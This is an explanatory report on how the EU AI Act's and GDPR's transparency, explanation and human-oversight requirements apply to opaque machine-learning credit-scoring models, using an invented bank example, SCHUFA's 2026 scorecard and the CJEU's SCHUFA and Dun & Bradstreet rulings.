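# How transparency and human oversight requirements apply to opaque machine learning models

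## What makes a model opaque, and what transparency and oversight mean

A transparency rule requires someone to supply information about an AI system, such as that it is in use, how often it errs, or why it gave a particular result. A human oversight rule requires someone to ensure that people can watch the system while it runs and can disregard, override or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, contains both kinds of rules, as do voluntary documents from the US standards agency NIST and the international standards body ISO.

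Many of the systems these rules cover are built with machine learning. A programmer chooses each step of an ordinary program, but in machine learning, engineers choose only the general form of a model with many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure then tunes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a large set of past cases. The resulting model may predict very well even though no one chose, or even looked at, the particular steps it follows. A model is opaque (popularly, a "black box") when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output.

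### A bank buys a model it cannot read

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software vendor. Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The model takes several hundred inputs about each loan applicant and returns one number, an estimate of the chance of default. A loan officer looks at the number and the application, then decides. One applicant scores badly and the bank refuses the loan. When the applicant asks why, the officer has little besides the number to explain the decision.

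The case is invented but plausible. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, up from 17% two years earlier, and nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Bought credit models look rarer among the 13 banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) interviewed for *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most of which had built their own. Their models mainly inform a human decision, though some banks let them decide on small retail loans without a person.

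*AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the banks in those workshops mainly use models built from decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the income above a certain level? has the applicant moved in the past year?) that ends in a number. Anyone can read one tree. A common way to get better predictions is to grow a small tree, work out where it goes wrong, grow a second tree to correct those errors, and repeat this hundreds of times. A model with 500 trees, each six questions deep, has up to 32,000 end points, and each applicant's score is the sum of the numbers at 500 of them, one from each tree.

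Banks have a reason to use machine learning. Bauer, Franke and colleagues argue in *Institutionalizing explainability in credit scoring* that it widens the information lenders can use, which matters most for people with little credit history. They also argue that it makes the disclosure duties on which consumer protection rests less meaningful in practice.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the model's scale and complexity. The bank's model is opaque in all three ways, though not to the same people.

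Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. The vendor sells scores but keeps the trees to itself, partly to protect a product and partly, perhaps, to stop applicants from gaming the model. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity more or less by definition, and the vendor could limit it to the bank or a regulator under a duty of confidence. The worry about gaming is somewhat justified. *Transparency and Accountability*, a chapter of a textbook on machine-learning engineering, gives the hypothetical example of applicants who move money into an account for a while because they know that the model rewards a higher balance. Gaming is more of a problem when the inputs are weak stand-ins for creditworthiness, because applicants who know them can raise their scores without becoming better risks. If the inputs do make repayment more likely, applicants who change them to raise their scores also become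 better risks, which is what the lender wants.

Even if the vendor publishes everything, most applicants and loan officers are no better off, because reading code and statistics takes training. This applies to simple models too. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) observe in *Get Your Act Together* that the weights in a linear formula will probably mean nothing to a layperson. Disclosure helps people who lack this training only when it is combined with something else, such as teaching or an expert who reads the material on the applicant's behalf.

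Scale and complexity make a model opaque to experts too. An auditor with the complete files can print all 500 trees and check any question in any of them, but cannot hold the sum in mind and see why it came out high for one applicant and low for the next. Burrell attributed this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason. One of Burrell's examples was a small neural network (a model made of layers of simple connected units) that reads handwritten digits. A person might look for a loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's inner units did not divide the job up in any such way, and seeing all of them did not make the process intelligible. More disclosure cannot fix this, so the remedy has to be a simpler model or some substitute for following the computation.

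There is no sharp line at which a model becomes too complex to understand. The credit score that SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, introduced in March 2026 is an example of one that is easy to understand. It gives points for each of twelve criteria and adds them up, on a scale from 100 to 999. The previous score drew on about 250 data attributes, according to the lawyer Michael Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*.

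A scorecard like this is an interpretable model because a person can follow its computation directly. For payment defaults, SCHUFA gives 264 points to someone with none on record, 100 to someone who has just settled one, 135 a year after settlement and 152 after two years. It gives no score at all while a default is outstanding. For credit enquiries from companies outside banking, it gives 99 points for none or one in the past twelve months, 71 for two, 40 for three and 0 for four or more. So an applicant who settled a default a year ago and has three such enquiries scores 188 points less than an otherwise identical applicant with a clean record, 129 for the default and 59 for the enquiries. The applicant can check this by hand and can also work out how the score would change after another year.

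Lenders may give up some accuracy for this transparency. SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and that its corporate customers' tests confirm this, while Huertas advises firms to check whether twelve criteria distinguish credit risks finely enough for their purposes. By SCHUFA's count, about a quarter of the companies that used the older industry scores now use the new one.

### Four things that go by the name of transparency

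People use "transparency" to describe four different things. The bank in the example could tell the applicant that it uses AI, keep proper documents about the model, explain how the model works in general, or explain why the model gave this applicant this score. The bank can do some of these without the others.

Telling people that AI is in use mainly serves the affected person, here the applicant, and the public. People often do not know. *Transparency and Accountability* cites a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62% of the Facebook users studied were unaware that the site curated their feeds. Many had blamed their friends for the missing posts. A refused applicant who does not know that a model was involved may likewise blame the officer, and is unlikely to ask what data the model used. A sentence on the application form is enough to inform applicants, even if the model is opaque.

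Documentation covers what the vendor built the model for, which data it used, how it tested the model and where the model does badly. It is mainly for the deployer, who has to decide whether the model suits its customers, and the regulator, who has to check. Documentation too is possible for a model whose workings nobody can follow, and it can be what users most want. The same textbook chapter describes radiologists who were asked what they needed to know before trusting a system for cancer prognosis. Many of their questions were about how it performed against human experts, the data behind it, and the kinds of case it handled poorly.

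A general explanation of the model covers which inputs count, how much, and in what combination. The bank's risk staff need one, and so does a regulator who wants to examine the model itself and not only its documentation. A scorecard can serve as its own general explanation, and SCHUFA can publish it. If a model has 500 trees, any explanation short enough to read will leave out part of how it works.

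An explanation of a single output can help the applicant contest the refusal or do better next time, and help the loan officer decide whether to follow the score. A scorecard shows directly how each input affected the score, but an opaque model requires a separate method, run afterwards, to estimate which inputs drove it. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and the main test of it is fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model computed.

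ECB supervisors found no common understanding of "explainability" among the participating banks. Most banks said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions. Some could identify the risk factors behind an output but could not describe the process that combined them. These are the banks' own accounts, which the ECB did not set out to assess. Singh and colleagues add that a few banks seemed to lack a full view of how some of their models arrive at results.

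Some of the confusion about transparency arises because computer scientists and lawyers use the word differently. Computer scientists, according to Gyevnar and colleagues, tend to treat it as a property of the algorithm alone, so a transparent model is much the same as an interpretable one. Lawyers treat it as a quality of the whole arrangement between a system, the people who build and use it, and the society around it, and they value it for what it makes possible, such as allocating blame or challenging a decision. A "transparent black box" is therefore a contradiction in the computer scientists' sense, but not necessarily in the lawyers'. The lawyers' broader sense fits the rules better. In this sense, transparency means that information about a system is available to those who use it, check it or are affected by its results, and this information need not include an account of how the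 model computes.

### Oversight, and why it is not the same as understanding

The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI helped to spread three terms for human oversight, which differ in how closely a person is involved in individual decisions. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. At the bank, no refusal would go out until the loan officer had reviewed the case and agreed. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while someone monitors it and steps in when necessary. The bank's model would refuse people automatically, and a team would watch the refusal rates and halt the model if they jumped. A human in command decides whether, when and for what to use the system. At the bank this is the board, which approved the purchase and could restrict the model to small loans or withdraw it.

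*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same terms with a physician who reviews a suggested diagnosis, a remote operator who takes over an autonomous vehicle in an emergency, and regulators who set ethical guidelines for AI in healthcare. A bank can have all three arrangements at once, but it can also have less human oversight than it thinks. Some banks in the ECB workshops used "human in the loop" for an employee who explains the credit decision to a customer on request. That is a form of transparency, and perhaps a useful one, but the employee is involved only after the decision has been made.

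None of these arrangements requires anyone to understand the model. The loan officer can set the score aside and grant the loan, and the board can switch the model off and go back to a scorecard without anyone having examined its decision trees. But the officer has no reason to overrule this score rather than the one before it. The power to stop a system is real even when the person holding it doesn't understand how the system works, but that person may have little basis for deciding when to use it.

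The readable German score is an example of the reverse case. The consumer federation vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) collects complaints that reached German consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. They are striking individual cases, and vzbv warns against inferring from them how common such problems are. Some people could not work out their scores even though the points are public, which suggests that publication had not cured the lack of skill. Others understood how the scoring affected them. One regularly compares providers and knows that switching loses points. Another, aged 22, objected to being marked down for the short histories that are normal at that age. The published points support this complaint, since full marks require 20 years with SCHUFA for the oldest bank contract and 15 for the oldest credit card. A 22-year-old can see exactly which points are missing but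 can gain most of them only by waiting.

Being able to follow a computation also does not settle whether its criteria are good. One complainant in the vzbv report asked what a flat had to do with finances, a question that checking the arithmetic cannot answer. SCHUFA defends such criteria with statistics, saying, for instance, that people with several recent enquiries default more often. The person scored may accept the statistic and still want someone with authority to look at their particular case, which is a request for oversight rather than for more information.

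So the bank could tell its applicants a lot about a model that nobody can follow, and give an officer full authority over it, and it would still be unclear whether the bank had done its duty. That depends on what the legal and technical texts require, particularly whether they require anyone to understand how the model computes. It also depends on whether an opaque model can meet those requirements, through explanations added afterwards or through testing and documentation, or whether the bank has to buy a simpler one. Finally, it depends on the purpose of the duties. A long enough record of good results might one day justify relaxing them if they exist because nobody should trust the model or the bank unchecked, but not if they exist so that a person still makes the decisions about other people.

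## What the EU AI Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act reserves its detailed transparency and oversight duties for high-risk systems, and the bank's credit model is one of them. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or assign them credit scores, except systems used to detect financial fraud. A provider can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that a listed system does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessor. But systems that profile people never qualify for this exemption, and predicting whether a particular applicant will repay is profiling.

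A high-risk lending system remains high-risk even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high ...", as quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, this is because oversight does not change a system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Oversight is also one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so if it removed the classification, a provider could avoid all the other duties by fulfilling that one.

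The Act consists of binding articles and introductory recitals, which explain the articles but create no duties. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of the Act in July 2026. It postponed Articles 12, 13 and 14, which contain the core rules on transparency and oversight, but did not change their wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act's new wording beside the old.

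### What the vendor must supply

Article 13(1) requires the vendor, as provider, to design the model so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the bank, as deployer, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The degree of transparency required depends on the vendor's and the bank's obligations under other articles. For example, the bank has to monitor the model, so it needs to know enough to notice when something goes wrong. Article 13 gives the loan applicant no rights, because it only covers what a provider owes a deployer.

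The vendor must also write instructions for use. Article 13(3) lists what they must contain, and the European Commission's *Article 13* reproduces the current text. The table gives the main items, with invented entries for the bank's model.

| Item | Condition | What the vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | None | Consumer loans up to €50,000, not mortgages or business loans |
| Accuracy, and what may affect it | None | How well the score separated defaulters from other borrowers in tests; expect worse results in a recession |
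| Foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None | Recent immigrants may score badly because their credit histories are short |
| Capabilities that help to explain the output | "Where applicable" | A tool that lists the inputs with the most influence on each score |
| Performance for particular groups | "When appropriate" | Error rates by age band |
| Input and training data | "When appropriate" | Loans made in three countries between 2015 and 2024 |
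| Information for interpreting the output | "Where applicable" | A score of 0.12 means that about 12 in 100 such applicants default within a year |
| Human oversight measures | None | An officer reviews every refusal before it goes out |
| How to collect and read the logs | "Where relevant" | Where the software stores its records and what each field means |

The vendor can provide nearly all of this information even if nobody has ever traced a score through the 500 trees. The accuracy figures come from testing, and the description of the data comes from the vendor's own records. The exception is the item on explaining the output, which is required only "where applicable". This most naturally means that the vendor must describe such a capability if the system has one, so a vendor whose model has none could leave the item out rather than build an explanation tool. But the general duty in Article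 13(1) has no such qualifier, so this vendor would still have to show that the bank can interpret the scores in some other way.

The vendor must also prepare technical documentation for regulators, who get more information than the bank does. Annex IV requires this documentation to cover the system's general logic, the goal its designers optimised it for and "the relevance of the different parameters". The vendor can easily explain that training adds trees to reduce errors on past loans, but the relevance of the parameters is harder to explain. If "parameters" means the several hundred inputs, the vendor can rank them by influence. But engineers normally use the word for the numbers that training adjusts, and so does the Act when it defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". The bank's model has tens of thousands of these numbers, and nobody could usefully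 describe the relevance of each.

Article 12 also requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. These logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A sensible log for the credit model would hold the date, the model version, the inputs, the score and the officer's decision. Recording this information is no harder when the model is opaque. An auditor could use the log to count how often officers overrule the model, or to rerun a disputed score and confirm that the model produced it, but would not learn why the model gave that score.

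### What the people overseeing the model must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. At the bank, the main risk is to fundamental rights, for example if the model treats some group of applicants unfairly.

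The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The vendor can build them into the software where technically feasible, or specify them for the bank to carry out. A bank that lets the model refuse loans by itself would need stronger measures than one whose officers decide every case, though it could argue for lighter ones if the loans were very small.

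Article 14(4) then lists five things that the vendor must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. The loan officer knows from the instructions that the model is less reliable for, say, self-employed applicants, and the bank's risk team watches for sudden changes in the refusal rate.
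- (b) Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The vendor might have the officer record a view of the application before the score appears.
- (c) Correctly interpret the output, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods.
- (d) Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The officer can grant the loan despite the score.
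- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar. The bank can switch the model off.

The vendor can provide for abilities (b), (d) and (e) with any kind of model, through screen design, permissions and a fallback procedure. Whether officers then resist automation bias has to be tested experimentally. Ability (a) is mostly achievable too, since it concerns what the system can and cannot do rather than how it computes. Monitoring is harder with an opaque model, because a jump in refusals is easy to see in the statistics but one badly wrong score among thousands looks like any other. An opaque model causes the most trouble for ability (c), because it is unclear what an officer who cannot follow the model must know to interpret its output correctly.

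Article 14(4) requires the vendor to enable the overseers to do their job, but not to guarantee that they succeed. The vendor is not in breach just because an officer misreads one score. But the vendor would struggle to defend a screen that showed only a number and did not indicate whether a high score was good or bad.

Article 14(5) has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a false match can do a lot of damage in these areas. The rule also does not apply to the bank, even if it checks an applicant's face against a passport photo, because the Act treats confirming that people are who they claim to be as a separate, less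 strictly regulated case.

The two-person check can work with an opaque model because people can often compare two faces themselves without knowing how the system found the match. A loan officer can't check a credit score this way because no one knows yet whether the applicant will default. A second officer would add little unless they assessed the application independently.

### What the bank must do

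Article 26 requires the bank, as deployer, to follow the instructions for use and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because a loan officer who needs a manager's permission to overrule the score, or who loses pay for each score overruled, can hardly use the power to override in Article 14(4)(d), even if the software provides it. Competence is harder to judge because the Act does not specify whether it means knowledge of lending, statistics or the particular model, though the officer presumably needs some of each.

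The bank must also ensure that the data it feeds into the model are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. It must monitor the model, and if it has reason to think that using the model as instructed presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend use and tell the vendor and the authorities. A bank meets the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules that already apply to it under EU financial services law. It must keep the logs it controls, normally for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk AI system in decisions about them.

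Deployers of credit-scoring systems, such as banks, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. Under Article 27, the bank describes who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed, how people will oversee the system and what the bank will do if harm occurs. The bank takes its information about risks from the vendor's instructions, so vague instructions tend to produce a vague assessment. It notifies the authority of the results.

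Under Article 25, a bank can also become the provider of a vendor's system by putting its own name on it or substantially modifying it. Retraining the model on data about the bank's own customers might count as a substantial modification if the vendor had not planned for it in the original assessment and the change affected compliance. The bank would then have to meet the requirements of Articles 12 to 14 for a model it cannot interpret. The vendor would have to provide documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted technical access, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Banks that build their own models, as most of those in the ECB's workshops did, are both provider and deployer.

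The 2026 amendment softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4. The article used to require providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that a stringent duty would not suit every kind of organisation and that it burdened smaller firms in particular. The change affects the loan officer less than colleagues such as the manager who sets lending targets or the employee who answers complaints, because Article 26 still requires competence and training of anyone who oversees a high-risk system.

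### Strict and lenient readings of "interpret"

Article 3 lists the Act's definitions, but it does not define "interpret", "transparency" or "human oversight". So the Act leaves room for disagreement about what the loan officer has to be able to do with a score of 0.12.

On a lenient reading, the officer can interpret a score of 0.12 by knowing that about 12 in 100 such applicants default within a year and how far to rely on that estimate. The instructions may warn, for example, that it is rough for people with short credit histories. Good testing and documentation can provide this information for any model. On a strict reading, the officer also has to know why this applicant got 0.12 rather than 0.03, for example because of two late payments and a recent move.

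The best support for the strict reading is a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 72*. It presents the transparency requirement as a response to concerns about opacity and complexity, and states that providers should design high-risk systems so that deployers can "understand how the AI system works". The Commission's short summary of Article 13 also uses "understand" where the article uses "interpret", although the Commission notes that its summaries have no legal force. The structure of Article 14(4) provides another argument. If it were enough to know what the number means and how reliable it is, ability (c) would add little to ability (a), which already covers capacities and limitations. This argument has only limited force, because people can misread even a plain percentage, and a separate requirement to read it correctly would therefore still be useful.

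The lenient reading has more support in the articles themselves. Articles 13(1) and 14(4)(c) both require that people be able to interpret the output, not the model. Article 13(3) lists information that helps to explain the output separately from information for interpreting it, which suggests that explaining and interpreting are different. Article 14(4)(c) refers to the interpretation tools "available", so people may apparently interpret the output with whatever tools exist. And the legislators used the word "explanations" in Article 86, where they wanted affected people to receive them.

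The wording of the articles therefore seems to support the lenient reading, while the recital's account of their purpose seems to support the strict one. A court may use a recital to settle what an unclear word means, but not to create a duty that the articles lack, so the choice between the readings depends largely on how unclear the court finds "interpret". The strict reading can also be more or less demanding. Knowing why an applicant scored badly could mean following the model's whole computation, or just having a reliable account of the main factors, which a separate explanation method might supply.

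Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the requirements in a way that takes account of their purpose and of "the generally acknowledged state of the art". A vendor could argue that no known method makes the sum of 500 trees intelligible, so the law cannot demand it. A regulator could answer that the state of the art also includes readable models, and that if one of them predicts defaults about as well, the vendor has no good reason to sell the bank something less transparent. The requirement can also tighten over time without any change to the Act, because an explanation tool that is adequate when the duties begin may no longer be adequate once better ones are in common use.

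No clause of the law bans opaque models. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. All of them concern what a system does or what people use it for, not whether anyone can follow its computation. The Commission gives as one reason for the rules that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, so the EU knew about the problem and chose to regulate these systems rather than forbid them. A strict enough reading of Article 13(1) would still effectively ban the use of some models in high-risk systems, because nobody can give the deployer a sufficiently reliable explanation for them.

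The vendor will be the first to choose between the readings, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems check their own compliance through internal control (Annex VI), without an outside assessor. Vendors have an interest in choosing the lenient reading. The bank can counter this by writing stricter terms into the contract, and the authorities can later ask the vendor to demonstrate compliance.

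Commission guidelines may eventually narrow the gap. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and the Commission announces in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that guidelines on the high-risk requirements will follow. As of early December 2026, none on Articles 13 and 14 appear to be out, and the classification guidelines still seem to be a draft. They were due on 2 February, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* by the privacy association IAPP, but the draft came out in May. The consultation on it ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy. No such guidelines are binding, since only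 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Some national authorities have moved faster. AESIA, Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published the *Human oversight guideline*, a practical guide of more than thirty pages on Article 14 alone. The guide is based on the June 2024 text of the Act, but vendors can still use it because the later amendment did not change Article 14. It is one agency's advice, however, and a court or another country's authority could disagree with it.

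### What the public learns

Article 50, the part of the Act that most people will come across, requires disclosure that AI is in use. Providers must design chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the results as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, shortly after the Commission issued guidelines on them, as Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*.

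Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose how a model works. If the bank has a chatbot that takes loan applications, the chatbot has to be recognisable as AI. Article 50 does not cover the scoring model behind it, because that model does not interact with the applicant. The applicant learns that the model was involved only because Article 26 requires the bank to tell them, and they have to ask for anything more, such as the explanation under Article 86.

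In *Reclaiming transparency* (2023), Madalina Busuioc, Deirdre Curtin and Marco Almada criticised the draft Act for directing information to deployers and regulators more than to the public. Their criticism largely applies to the final text. The instructions for use go to the bank, and the technical documentation stays with the vendor for the authorities to inspect. The bank sends the results of its rights assessment to the authority, not to its customers. The public can consult an EU database in which providers register high-risk systems, but the entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are in a non-public section.

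Publishing a model in full would do harm. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, from Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection, gives the example of a pricing model that a competitor could replicate at a fraction of the cost, perhaps also extracting business secrets. The AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, therefore both provide ways to give regulators the information they need while protecting secrecy. A regulator can examine the model on the public's behalf and probably understands more of it than most applicants would.

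This reply is good for the decision trees but weaker for the rest of what the vendor supplies. A competitor could not rebuild the credit model from its error rates by age band or from a list of the groups for which it is unreliable. An applicant in one of those groups, however, could use that information to challenge a refusal. The reply also depends on regulators having the time and skill to examine the files. If they rarely do, secrecy protects the vendor and nobody checks the model on the applicant's behalf.

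### When the duties begin

The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the amending regulation's recitals, the dates moved because delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures had made compliance more burdensome than expected. More than 110 EU-based businesses had also lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP.

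The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took force on 27 July, six days before the original duties would have started (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. That must be a mistake, because the regulation records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The briefing also reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

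For now, the bank must support its staff's AI literacy and, if it has a chatbot, the chatbot must be recognisable as AI. The bank has no legal right yet to demand Article 13 instructions from the vendor, and it may not have one after December 2027 either. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was already on the market or in service before the high-risk duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on, although the ban on prohibited practices applies regardless. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, but no such deadline applies to a private bank. If the bank buys its model in 2026 and the vendor never redesigns it, the officers could keep using it for years without the high-risk duties applying.

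## What a person judged by an opaque model is owed

The AI Act's instructions for use go to the bank, so the refused applicant has to look elsewhere for an explanation. The main source is the GDPR, which has applied since 2018 and covers the bank's model regardless of the AI Act's timetable. It places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process someone's personal data, which here is the bank.

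### The GDPR's rights and the dispute over them

Three articles of the GDPR require the bank to disclose that it makes automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences for the applicant. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data from the applicant, Article 14 when it gets data from another source, such as a credit bureau, and Article 15 when the applicant asks.

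Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. One of the GDPR's recitals gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

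The word "explanation" appears in none of these articles, only in recital 71, which lists an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that the law gives people only a right to be informed. A recital creates no duty, and the legislators had considered including a right to explanation in the binding text but left it out. Articles 13 and 14 also apply when the bank obtains the data, before it makes a decision, so the "logic involved" can only mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, presumably with the same meaning. On this view, the bank could say that its model considers income, debts and payment history, and would not have to say why this applicant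 scored 0.12.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They took "meaningful" to mean meaningful to the recipient, who must at least be able to use the information to exercise their rights. An applicant who knows only that income counts can hardly contest a particular refusal. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining a system differs much from explaining one of its decisions, since a good enough account of the system, combined with the applicant's data, would explain the result. This argument is more convincing for a scorecard than for a model made up of 500 decision trees.

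Even on the more generous view, the strongest rights applied only to solely automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues warned that a bank might escape Article 22 by giving a person a nominal role in the decision.

### When the score is itself the decision

The bank's loan officer looks at the score before deciding, so the refusal is not obviously a solely automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. It was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

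A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase the entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

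Article 22 applies when a decision is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects a person. The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling, so it met the requirement of solely automated processing. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is low, so the score itself affected OQ significantly.

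The Court also pointed to a gap that would open if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain anything because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain the score because lenders generally lack the information. The Court therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a third party "draws strongly" in deciding whether to contract with someone. The lawyer Ruth Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties under Article 22 now fall on the agency as well as the lender. Such scoring is also unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted.

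After this judgment, how loan officers use a score matters more than where they come in the procedure. If they refuse nearly everyone who scores badly, the score still falls under Article 22, even though they sign the decisions. The Court gave no percentage, so it is unclear whether Article 22 would apply if officers followed bad scores in, say, 60% of cases. Officers who usually follow the score are not necessarily careless, since the score may be good, but the test is how much they rely on it, whether or not they are right to.

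Unlike OQ's lender, the bank runs the bought model itself and is the controller for both the score and the refusal. It could argue that the CJEU was worried about a gap between two organisations, which does not exist here. But if a score can be a decision because it practically determines the outcome, who produced it seems irrelevant. A cautious bank would assume that Article 22 applies.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, in the same package as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The proposal would turn the right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also let a lender treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The applicant would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Parliament and Council were still negotiating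 the GDPR changes when the AI amendments entered into force in July 2026, according to White & Case.

### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of the dispute between Wachter and colleagues and Selbst and Powles. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness as insufficient. The agency told CK that it had given certain sociodemographic data "equal weighting" and withheld the rest as trade secrets. Yet the information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good.

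An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its duty even though the agency had disclosed nothing more. CK challenged this decision, and the next court appointed an expert to work out what she was owed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

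The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it gave. It based this right on Article 15, read together with recital 71. Its main reason, close to Selbst and Powles's, was that people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly contest it. The right still covers only automated decisions, so it is very important that the SCHUFA judgment widened that category.

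The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, so the bank could not comply by printing out its 500 trees. The Court also ruled that complexity does not remove the duty, so the bank could not argue that its model is too complicated to explain. The applicant must at least be able to understand which of their personal data the model used.

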